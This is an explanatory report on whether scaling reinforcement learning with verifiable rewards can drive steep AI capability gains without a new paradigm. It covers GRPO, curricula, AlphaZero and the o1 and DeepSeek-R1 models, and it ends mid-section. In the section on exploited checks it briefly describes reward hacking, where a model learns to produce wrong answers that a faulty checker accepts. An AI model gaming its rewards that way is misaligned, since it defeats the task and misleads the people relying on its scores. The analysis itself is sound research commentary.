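# Can scaling one training technique produce a steep climb in AI capability without a new paradigm?

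## What a training technique is, and what would count as a new paradigm

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Almost everything it can do comes from training, which automatically adjusts billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters) so that its output scores better on some measure. A training technique specifies what the model learns from, how its output is scored, and how the parameters change in response. Developers apply several techniques one after another to build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

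Progress under these techniques has been uneven. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In April 2024, the best ECI score started rising about 90% faster than before. A trend break is a date like this, when the slope of a capability measure changes, and a steep climb is a rise clearly faster than the earlier trend.

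A steep climb in AI capability can come from giving an existing technique more compute (computing power) and more and harder problems, on the scaling account, while on the breakthrough account it needs a new idea that scaling the old technique would not have replaced. The argument centres on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems and an automatic check marks its answers.

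### Pretraining and the base model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through a very large body of text and code and predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, at each position. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over all positions, and a lower loss means better predictions.

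Pretraining produces the base model. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the surrounding software that runs the model and gives it tools) lets it apply the knowledge. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts even more weight on pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing the many other methods in modern AI as mostly ways of making use of the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large corpus. The base model matters for any claim about reinforcement learning because the same later training can give quite different results on a better one.

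### One step of RLVR

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version of RLVR, the model writes a group of separate attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem. Suppose it writes eight attempts at 17 × 24. Two reach the correct answer, 408, and six make a mistake, perhaps by dropping a carried digit.

Next comes the check. In the experiments of Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a script pulls the final answer out of the model's text and compares it with the known answer. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The eight rewards here are two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. GRPO then gives each rollout an "advantage":

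advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Each correct rollout gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program adjusts the parameters so that tokens in the correct rollouts become more likely and tokens in the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far one step can move the model. It then repeats this on other problems, often for thousands of steps.

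This signal is blunt because, as *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, the same advantage applies to every token in a rollout. A pointless detour on the way to 408 is reinforced as much as the multiplication itself, and a rollout that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out gets full credit. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the method still works because of pretraining. On their account, a base model already has enough knowledge and logic for sound reasoning to reach the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding the answer alone raises the share of sound reasoning.

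If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The useful problems are the ones it solves some of the time, which is why *DSDR* (2026), a paper on keeping rollouts varied, stresses that the learning signal depends on rewards differing within the group.

RLVR suits mathematics and programming because a machine can easily check the result. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) adds that in these fields such rewards are less open to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. For longer work, such as repairing a piece of software, training uses an environment instead of a single problem. An environment consists of a task, its tools and the check that scores the result.

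### Pass@k and test-time compute

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model in the example has a pass@1 of 25% and its attempts are independent, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. If training then lifts pass@1 to 95%, users would see an unreliable model become reliable, even though pass@8 could rise by at most about 10 percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR also lets a model solve problems that the base model almost never solves, or only makes it reliable on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. Wen and colleagues trace this dispute through several conflicting experiments.

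Test-time compute is computation spent while answering, through longer reasoning, more attempts, or more agents (copies of a model working with tools) on the same task. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reproduces results for OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, in which accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. The effects of test-time compute and training are hard to separate. Tan and colleagues found that their larger models wrote longer answers as reinforcement learning went on, so some of the improvement that seems to come from better training may come from more computation per answer.

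### The two accounts at full strength

The scaling account is persuasive because the returns can be so regular. Microsoft AI (2026) reported that the reinforcement learning set-up for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 was built for log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of compute yields roughly the same improvement. If that holds, a lab that goes from doubling its reinforcement learning compute once a year to doubling it every three months will progress four times as fast without needing a new idea.

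OpenAI is the usual historical case. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and credits 18 months of gains to post-training (everything after pretraining) and more reinforcement learning alone. Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 support this account. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. This is strong evidence that the gains came after pretraining, but weaker evidence that they came purely from scaling, because post-training includes many methods. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 18 months of gains came from bigger runs of the o1 recipe and how much came from changes to the recipe.

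A defender of the breakthrough account can start from the same log-linear curve. If every equal gain costs a multiple of the one before, a lab that only scales must raise its spending exponentially to keep its pace, and faster still to speed up. Eventually the money or the chips run out. New ideas let a field start on a new curve, as seems to have happened in 2024. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the scaling of pretraining had nearly stopped, apart from GPT-4.5, which used ten times more compute and was soon retired by OpenAI. Labs turned instead to heavy reinforcement learning on models they had already pretrained.

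The change shows up in measurements of AI capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four capability measures and compared how well each predicted later results. On three of the four, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times steeper. On this reading, everything labs have since gained by scaling RLVR comes from one breakthrough, and the next steep climb will need another breakthrough.

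*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5's greater size as the exception. These facts are not much in dispute, but someone who favours scaling will emphasise the post-training, while someone who favours breakthroughs will emphasise the shift to reasoning models.

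### "Could explain" and "does explain"

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating the claim that scaling could produce a steep climb with the claim that it did produce a particular one. Experiments can test the first claim by holding the base model fixed, raising only the reinforcement learning compute, and measuring how fast the scores go up. Testing the second calls for records of what a given lab changed and when, or preferably ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one ingredient and hold the others fixed.

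In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed in late 2026 that the slope of OpenAI's ECI scores had roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why the second break shouldn't be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at a different company. The two breaks match in size and shape, which is a persuasive argument that reinforcement learning could have caused Anthropic's speed-up. It is a much less persuasive argument that it did, because similar curves can have different causes.

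METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and reached a different view of the speed-up as it stood in October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance with research. METR also thinks that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which is when nostalgebraist dates the break, so the two readings conflict less than they first appear to. Outsiders will struggle to investigate further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

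### What would count as a new paradigm

Researchers use the word "paradigm" loosely. *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, a slide deck by Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, labels next-word prediction "Paradigm 1" and reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning "Paradigm 2". Other writers count test-time compute as a separate paradigm. The choice of definition can settle the argument in advance. If every useful trick is a paradigm, then every steep climb had one behind it, and the breakthrough account is true by definition. The same goes for the scaling account if only the replacement of neural networks would count.

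In this report, a change counts as a new paradigm if it alters what a model learns from or how it learns, and if scaling up the old method could not match it on a realistic budget. The definition needs both conditions to avoid settling the report's question in advance. The table applies them to four kinds of change.

| Change | Does it alter what the model learns from, or how? | Could more of the old method match it? | Result |
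|---|---|---|---|
| A larger set of problems | No | It is more of the old method | Not a new paradigm |
| A better optimiser (the rule that turns rewards or errors into parameter changes) | Slightly: the data and reward stay the same | Usually, with extra compute | Not a new paradigm, with some doubtful cases |
| The reasoning models of 2024 | Yes: the model learns from its own checked attempts as well as from text | Probably not at the budgets of the time | New relative to pretraining |
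| A new learning signal, such as a reliable grader for work that no script can check | Yes | Depends on the signal | New only if it also meets the budget condition |

Whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm depends on the date. RLVR was a new paradigm in 2024, when the alternative was more pretraining. By 2026 it is the technique in use, and a lab that runs ten times more of it is scaling. Even the 2024 classification is a judgement, because no lab is known to have spent a comparable sum on pretraining alone to see whether it would catch up. Developers had also already used reinforcement learning with human ratings to train language models, so the new elements were long reasoning and automatic checks.

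The definition is blurry for optimisers and other efficiency gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that do little at small compute scales and a lot at large ones. Its example, with invented numbers, is a network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. In a small trial, this design would look like a tweak. At the larger scale, it would be worth as much as quadrupling the budget, which a rich lab might still be able to afford. Nobody could afford a thousandfold increase, but the definition doesn't specify where between four and a thousand an increase stops being "realistic". Several modest improvements can also multiply into a gain that no budget could match, even though none of them would count as a new paradigm alone.

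### Three other causes to watch

Better pretraining, which neither account puts first, can also cause a steep climb, and OpenAI's own figures make it a serious candidate for 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's code and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times faster. The test set is small, as Mowshowitz notes, and one critic suspects that OpenAI's measurement method produced the shape of the curve. Still, anyone who credits a 2026 model's gains to reinforcement learning has to allow for a much better base model.

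More test-time compute, meaning more computation when a model answers, is another candidate. Its effect is especially hard to isolate in 2024 because, as Epoch AI cautions, labs scaled it up, leaned more heavily on reinforcement learning and introduced written reasoning within the same few months. Of the four measures, only WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, so the gains elsewhere may have relied on extra attempts and tools, or labs may not have trained for such conditions. The test could also have too little data to show an acceleration, since it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

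The last explanation is AI speeding up research, which is METR's leading explanation for Anthropic. It is less direct than the others, because faster research improves capability only by way of more efficient pretraining, better environments, larger training runs that work the first time, or a new idea. So even if METR's 80% is right, the AI-assisted researchers could have been either scaling a known technique or finding a new one.

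## How training on harder problems could produce a steep climb

More of the same training usually brings diminishing returns, so defenders of the scaling account have to explain why it would speed up progress instead. Their explanation depends on which problems a model can learn from, how small gains in reliability affect performance on long tasks, and how those gains appear in test scores.

### When a problem teaches

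GRPO, as noted, learns only from groups with mixed results. If the model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts, then all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of 16 this gives:

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group |
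|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 15% |

The model therefore learns as little from a problem it solves 99% of the time as from one it fails 99% of the time. A fixed set of problems becomes less useful for training as the model masters it, but improvement also lets the model learn from problems that were previously too hard. If its success rate p on a hard problem rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the model still nearly always fails, but mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures, occur about nine times as often.

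Both effects show up in experiments. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, pooled about 78,000 open-source maths problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. Only 12% of the problems gave a mixed group. The model failed about 6% every time and solved all the rest every time. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 grade-school maths problems while a small model trained, and its average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. At the start 270 of the problems were of medium difficulty for the model. By the end only 56 of those still were, and the whole medium group had shrunk to 160. (Some of this movement is sampling noise, since each estimate rests on 32 attempts.)

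Training can also bring new problems within a model's reach. Lu and colleagues went back to about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts. With eight new attempts at each, the original model produced mixed groups, with some attempts right and some wrong, on 118 of them. After training on new problems that required similar reasoning, it produced mixed groups on 296 and solved another 14 every time. The model did not improve entirely on its own, because the new problems came from solutions written by other strong models.

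Training on harder problems could let a lab keep improving its models at the old rate when progress on a fixed problem set would have levelled off. A steeper climb needs something more, such as faster growth in compute, a much better problem set, or long tasks, where small gains in reliability at each step can compound into a large gain in overall success.

### Small gains on long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability r, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The model then finishes the task with probability r^n, and it succeeds half the time on tasks that are ln 0.5 ÷ ln r steps long. That length is about 69 steps when r is 99% and about 138 when r is 99.5%. Raising reliability by half a percentage point doubles the length because it halves the error rate.

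The table applies the same assumptions to a 50-step task. Its last column uses the mixed-group formula for 16 attempts.

| Reliability per step | Length completed half the time | Success on a 50-step task | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.5% | 8% |
| 95% | 14 steps | 8% | 72% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 61% | almost 100% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 78% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 95% | 55% |

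On a benchmark made up of such tasks, with no partial credit, the score barely moves while the model goes from 90% to 95% reliability per step, then jumps from 8% to 61% as reliability reaches 99%. Someone who saw only the benchmark might well conclude that the lab had found a new idea, but a test with credit for each correct step would have shown 90%, 95% and 99%. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain a steep climb if a measure with partial credit also steepens at the same date.

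The last column matters more for the scaling account. At 90% reliability per step, the 50-step task is nearly useless for training, but at 95% it gives a learning signal most of the time. A gradual gain in reliability thus makes longer tasks usable for training, and practice on those can raise reliability further. If RLVR has a feedback loop that speeds up progress without a new idea, it is probably this one.

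The formula relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which real tasks break in several ways. Mistakes may cluster. Suppose the model is flawless on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average reliability is still 99%, but it finishes at least half of its tasks at any length. A task may also depend on one hard step. If the model can do that step only 10% of the time, its success rate on the task cannot exceed 10%, however reliable it becomes on the rest. Many research problems are plausibly like this. Early mistakes can also cause later ones, which makes long tasks harder than the formula implies. Recovering from errors makes long tasks easier. A model that errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten errors behaves like one with 99.9% reliability, so its half-way length rises from 69 steps to 693.

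Cost still limits progress, as it does on any log-linear curve. If each halving of the error rate requires multiplying compute by the same factor, progress speeds up only when spending grows faster or the feedback loop makes the next halving cheaper.

### The precedent of self-play

The best-known steep climb from increasingly hard practice came in board games. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI lab, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games to copy. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that a neural network, combined with a search through possible moves, plays against itself, starting from random play. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves and the winner, and the stronger network plays the next round. Each round makes the program slightly stronger, which gives it better games to learn from.

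Self-play solves the mixed-group problem automatically. Two equal players each win about half their games of Go, so the win rate p stays near 0.5 throughout training, from random moves to superhuman play.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. According to the magazine Discover, it was ready to overtake that version after 36 hours, and it had played 4.9 million games against itself by the end of the three days. After 40 days it had also passed AlphaGo Master, the version that beat the world number one, Ke Jie.

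AlphaZero followed two months later. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used nearly the same settings to train separate copies for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The table gives the training time each copy needed to overtake an established program, and the result of a 100-game match after training.

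| Game | Time to overtake a rival | Match opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Training took so few hours partly because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. The four hours of chess training amount to more than two years of work for a single chip.

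Training language models lacks some of the advantages that the game programs had. The rules of Go never change, and a program can use them to generate unlimited new games using only compute and to determine each winner without error. A maths problem doesn't get harder when the model improves, so somebody has to find or write harder ones, and the check on an answer may be wrong. The game programs also learned from a richer signal. Their search produced improved move probabilities at every position, and the network trained on all of them, whereas GRPO gives one number to a whole rollout.

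The AlphaGo Zero precedent also supports the view that a steep climb starts with a new idea. Silver and Hassabis list several differences from earlier versions, but they credit "the algorithmic change" with making AlphaGo Zero so much stronger and more efficient. Once the new learning method was in place, the program went from random moves to beating the best Go program of 2016 in three days without any further new ideas, and the method then worked in chess and shogi after small adjustments. RLVR in 2026 looks more like that later phase, provided that labs can find a substitute for self-play, which always gave the program an opponent at its own level.

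### Experiments that vary the difficulty

One substitute is a program that keeps choosing problems of the right difficulty. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, built such a program, AdaRFT. It needs a difficulty score for every problem, from 0 to 100, which they took from how often a reference model failed the problem in 128 attempts. Training begins with the easiest problems. After each batch, AdaRFT compares the model's success rate with a goal of 50% and moves its target difficulty:

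new target = old target + 50 × tanh(2 × (success rate − 0.5))

The tanh function limits the size of each change in target difficulty. If the model gets 70% of a batch right, for example, the target rises by 19 points. The goal is a 50% success rate because the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, p(1 − p) for success rate p, is greatest there, which suggests that the learning signal is strongest there too.

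Shi and colleagues trained two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on three sets of 10,000 problems: one mostly hard, one mostly easy and one evenly mixed. Each run lasted about 100 steps and used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. In all six comparisons, AdaRFT's final average score across six maths benchmarks was higher than plain PPO's, by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. Plain PPO needed 27% to 72% more steps to match the accuracy AdaRFT had reached partway through. Removing problems that were too easy or too hard before training did about as well as plain PPO, so the improvement seems to come from adjusting the target difficulty during training. The gains were smallest on the mostly easy set. With runs this short, it is hard to tell whether AdaRFT raises the accuracy a model can eventually reach or mainly gets it there sooner.

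*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion for science questions. It describes a training set that replaces mastered questions with harder ones as the model learns. With a larger pool of questions and about the same compute per pass, this approach beat random sampling and two fixed selections that left out the easier questions.

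Training on harder problems does not always help, however. Li and colleagues also tested a staged curriculum that moved the model to a harder band of problems whenever it stopped improving, and they re-measured difficulty as training went on. Accuracy on grade-school maths reached 65.9% in the band where the model solved two to four attempts out of eight, compared with 64.5% for staying with medium problems throughout and 64.4% for standard GRPO. When the curriculum went one band further, to problems with one to three successes in eight, accuracy fell to 64.1%. The drop occurred with all three random seeds. In the run that they report in most detail, the model also got worse at a separate set of problems from that hardest band, with accuracy falling from 52% to 45%.

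This result counts against the simplest version of the argument. At a success rate of 25%, a group of eight is mixed 90% of the time, so the model should have learned plenty from those problems. A mixed group is necessary for learning but evidently not sufficient. The study covers one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one easy benchmark, and larger models may tolerate harder problems. Still, gains of one to four points on small models are far smaller than a steep climb at the frontier. These experiments establish that the choice of problems matters when the algorithm stays the same.

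### Problems that the model never solves

The mixed-group formula leads to an objection to the scaling account. The problems most needed to expand what the model can do are those beyond its reach, where p is close to zero, so the model learns least from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an optimisation dead zone.

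More attempts help only up to a point. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that a problem with a success rate of 0.1% may need 10,000 or more attempts per training step for a stable update. The paper's method first trains the model to imitate several worked solutions to each problem it cannot solve. Once the model's success rate passes 5%, the method switches to reinforcement learning and uses more attempts on problems where progress stalls.

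Chen and colleagues tried this on a very weak model with 0.5 billion parameters, using problems in combinatorics and probability. A 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, wrote more solutions where the existing ones ran out. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 40.7% on the relevant part of the MATH-500 benchmark and from 2.6% to 14.2% on problems held back from the training collection. Three different reinforcement learning algorithms, starting from a model trained on one solution per problem, scored between 5.6% and 5.8% on the held-back problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that scaling mattered more than the design of the algorithm. A sceptic could answer that the worked solutions, which came from a much stronger model, were decisive.

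A smaller experiment in the same paper shows the dead zone and the way out of it. Chen and colleagues picked a competition problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had failed 4,096 times out of 4,096. After training on 50 solutions from QwQ-32B, the model succeeded in 7 of 512 attempts, or about 1.3%. At that rate, only about a fifth of groups of 16 attempts would have contained both successes and failures, but practically all groups of 512 did. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning with these larger groups raised the success rate to 80%. After another 80 steps, the model also passed 80% on eight variants of the problem with different numbers, so it had not just memorised an answer. Learning the original problem took roughly 25,000 attempts of about 10,000 tokens each.

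Other researchers get by with less help:

- Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, gave the model the opening part of a stronger model's solution and gradually took it away. Training on 128 previously unsolvable problems matched or beat ordinary GRPO on 2,000 problems.
- Cai and colleagues used teacher solutions to just 20 problems in each round of training, then went back to ordinary GRPO.
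- *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports that rewriting hard problems in other forms made up to 18.9% of them solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.
- Lu and colleagues showed gpt-oss-120b one simpler, solved sub-problem before each of 98 problems that it had always failed. It then solved 78 of them at least once.

Most of these replies rely on a stronger model, and a lab at the frontier doesn't have one. It can pay people to write solutions, or break problems into parts that its own model can solve. It can also let the model think for longer. On a set of the harder problems in their collection, Lu and colleagues found that raising the limit on answer length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, without a teacher model, cut the share that gpt-oss-120b always failed from 33% to 11%. Test-time compute can therefore help training by giving the model some successes to learn from on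 problems it used to always fail. It is also a rival explanation for the same gains. Whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model without any such help is a separate dispute.

### The supply of hard, checkable problems

A lab that can train on very hard problems still needs a supply of them, each with a reliable way to check answers. *Golden Goose* (2026) reports that gains increasingly level off on finite training data, and that hand-designed environments are limited in practice to hundreds of distinct ones. In programming, *Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026) finds that most earlier work depends on limited pools of real or curated problems. Hard problems are also in short supply in competition maths, where most of the 78,000 problems that Lu and colleagues pooled were too easy for an open-weight model.

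Developers can have models write the problems. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) produced 248,748 graduate-level problems in maths and physics this way. They took 9,573 topics from standard subject classifications and had gpt-oss-120b write problems on each. To get reference answers, they had the same model solve every problem eight times and kept the problems on which at least five answers agreed. Four small models trained on these problems improved by 7% to 18% on a new benchmark of similar problems.

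Agreement among eight attempts is a reasonable guide to correctness when the model writing the answers is far stronger than the one learning from them. It is less reliable at the frontier, where no stronger model is available. If the best model gives the same answer to a problem in five of eight attempts, the problem is almost by definition one it can already solve, and if those five attempts share a mistake, that mistake becomes the reference answer.

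Volume by itself achieves little in any case. Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with the same algorithm and settings on different sets of problems, and measured the average score on eight maths benchmarks with answers of up to 16,000 tokens:

| Training problems | Change from 61.2% |
|---|---|
| Full collection of about 78,000 | +1.1 points |
| *Golden Goose* problems, as released | +1.9 |
| Variants that a strong model wrote directly from hard problems | +5.6 |
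| The useful part of the collection | +5.8 |
| MagicBeanStalk problems | +8.6 |

MagicBeanStalk starts with a hard problem and a correct solution. A strong model splits the problem into easier parts and keeps the split only if seeing the solved parts helps a weaker model with the whole problem. It then writes harder versions of the smallest parts and combines them into new problems with the same structure as the original. Finally, the method keeps only the problems that gpt-oss-120b solves between one and seven times out of eight, with at least one complete answer inside the length limit. It produced at least one useful new problem from 75% of a sample of problems with no successful attempts, compared with 44% when a strong model simply wrote variations.

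This is some of the best evidence for the scaling account in the work on problem difficulty, because changing the problems while keeping the same algorithm multiplied the gain nearly eightfold. But the gain depends heavily on how long the model is allowed to think. With 32,000 tokens per answer, the trained model was only 1.5 points ahead of the original on the eight benchmarks, and the original at 32,000 tokens (75.9%) beat the trained model at 16,000 (69.6%). Much of the improvement at the shorter limit may therefore have come from learning to finish in time. On a harder set of 47 competition problems, however, the trained model was still 10.9 points ahead at 32,000 tokens, which suggests that it also gained some real ability.

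### Exploited checks and narrow gains

Harder problems make reward hacking a bigger danger. If a check wrongly accepts one incorrect answer in a hundred, about 1% of the rewarded attempts are wrong on problems that the model solves half the time, compared with 91% on problems that it solves once in a thousand attempts. On the harder problems, GRPO would mostly reinforce mistakes, and the model would get better at producing the kind of mistake that the check accepts.

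Checkers have to improve as the problems get harder. Aggarwal and colleagues found a widely used rule-based checker surprisingly fragile on complicated answers. For example, it treated −4ni and −4in as different. They collected 168 cases in which this checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed and human judges agreed with each other, and o3 was right in 94% of them. Better checkers are therefore available, though a language model used as a judge may have weaknesses that another model can learn to exploit. Formal proof checkers are much stricter, but someone has to state the problem formally and correctly. Ordinary software and office work often have no comparable checker, so a lab has to inspect rewarded attempts and repair or drop the tasks that the model has learned to cheat on. This work is slow, and it grows with the number of environments.

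The remaining objection is that practice on checkable problems may improve little else. CoScale-RL multiplied its model's accuracy in combinatorics and probability, but the model's score on a general set of reasoning puzzles went from 6.0% to 6.8%, which is within the margin of error. Other results are more encouraging. The models that Aggarwal and colleagues trained to produce formulas and matrices also improved on numerical and multiple-choice questions, including a science benchmark. *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) generated varied puzzle environments, each with its own program for making new instances and checking answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them also improved on maths benchmarks outside its training, and its score on BBEH, a difficult reasoning test, rose by 27% in relative terms. *ReSyn* also varied parts of its method and found that the diversity of tasks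 contributed significantly to the gains.

Defenders of scaling can reply that weak transfer is a reason to train on more kinds of task. That is fair, but doing so is expensive, and the jump from puzzles to maths is smaller than the jump from maths to running a company's accounts. If transfer stays this limited, scaled-up RLVR should produce its steepest climbs in maths and programming. A broad index such as the ECI would then overstate the general improvement to the extent that its benchmarks resemble the training tasks.

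## The first reasoning models: OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Maths and programming are also where RLVR produced its first steep climb in language models. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The models of 2026 solve far harder problems, but this climb is unusually easy to examine because DeepSeek published its training method.

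### From RLSlow to o1

The work behind o1 began at least a year before the public saw it. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that made its researchers confident they could scale the training of reasoning models. Pachocki and a colleague spent that night at the office, taking in that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. The essay doesn't describe the experiment or the base model, and it is an executive's memory of events three years earlier. If the date is right, public scores can climb steeply more than a year after the work that caused the climb, which makes it harder to match trend breaks to ideas.

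OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which includes two graphs of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute in one graph, and with the logarithm of compute used per answer in the other. OpenAI did not say how much compute either graph covers.

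The table compares o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o. Except for the Codeforces rating, the figures are pass@1 percentages.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| MATH (contest maths, mostly easier) | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
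| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

The largest gains came in subjects with checkable answers. MMLU scores had little room left to improve, but human raters also did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some natural-language tasks.

OpenAI tested o1 at its maximum test-time compute, but giving GPT-4o more computation per question probably would not have closed the gap. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on problems from 2024 maths competitions. GPT-4o solved 24.7% of them with answers averaging 711 tokens, while R1 solved 61.8% with about 8,800 tokens of reasoning. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens in total than R1 did but barely helped, because separate attempts cannot build on each other. Reinforcement learning had taught o1 and R1 to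 make use of a single long attempt, in which a model can find and fix its own mistakes.

Once a model had that skill, more test-time compute greatly improved its results. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, using the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 thus came from both training and test-time compute, and their contributions cannot be cleanly separated using OpenAI's figures.

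### The step to o3

The step from o1 to its successor, o3, looks closer to pure scaling, but o3 also gained new tools. OpenAI reported that it had increased both training compute and reasoning at answer time by another order of magnitude, and that reinforcement learning followed the same trend as GPT pretraining, with more compute giving better performance. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 could also browse the web, run Python code and edit images while reasoning. Because training compute, answer-time reasoning and tools all changed at once, the improvement from o1 to o3 does not measure the effect of ten times more reinforcement learning alone.

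An early version of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test adaptation to unfamiliar tasks. The technology site Beebom quotes the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, who called this "a genuine breakthrough" rather than an incremental improvement. Beebom adds that the score came from a high-compute setting and that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. Chollet's assessment is compatible with OpenAI's account, since he was describing what the model could do and OpenAI was describing how it had trained the model. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the jump came mostly from more compute, even though it looked like a breakthrough to a well-known sceptic.

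### The public recipe of R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. The one that matters most here is R1-Zero, because it leaves out almost everything except reinforcement learning.

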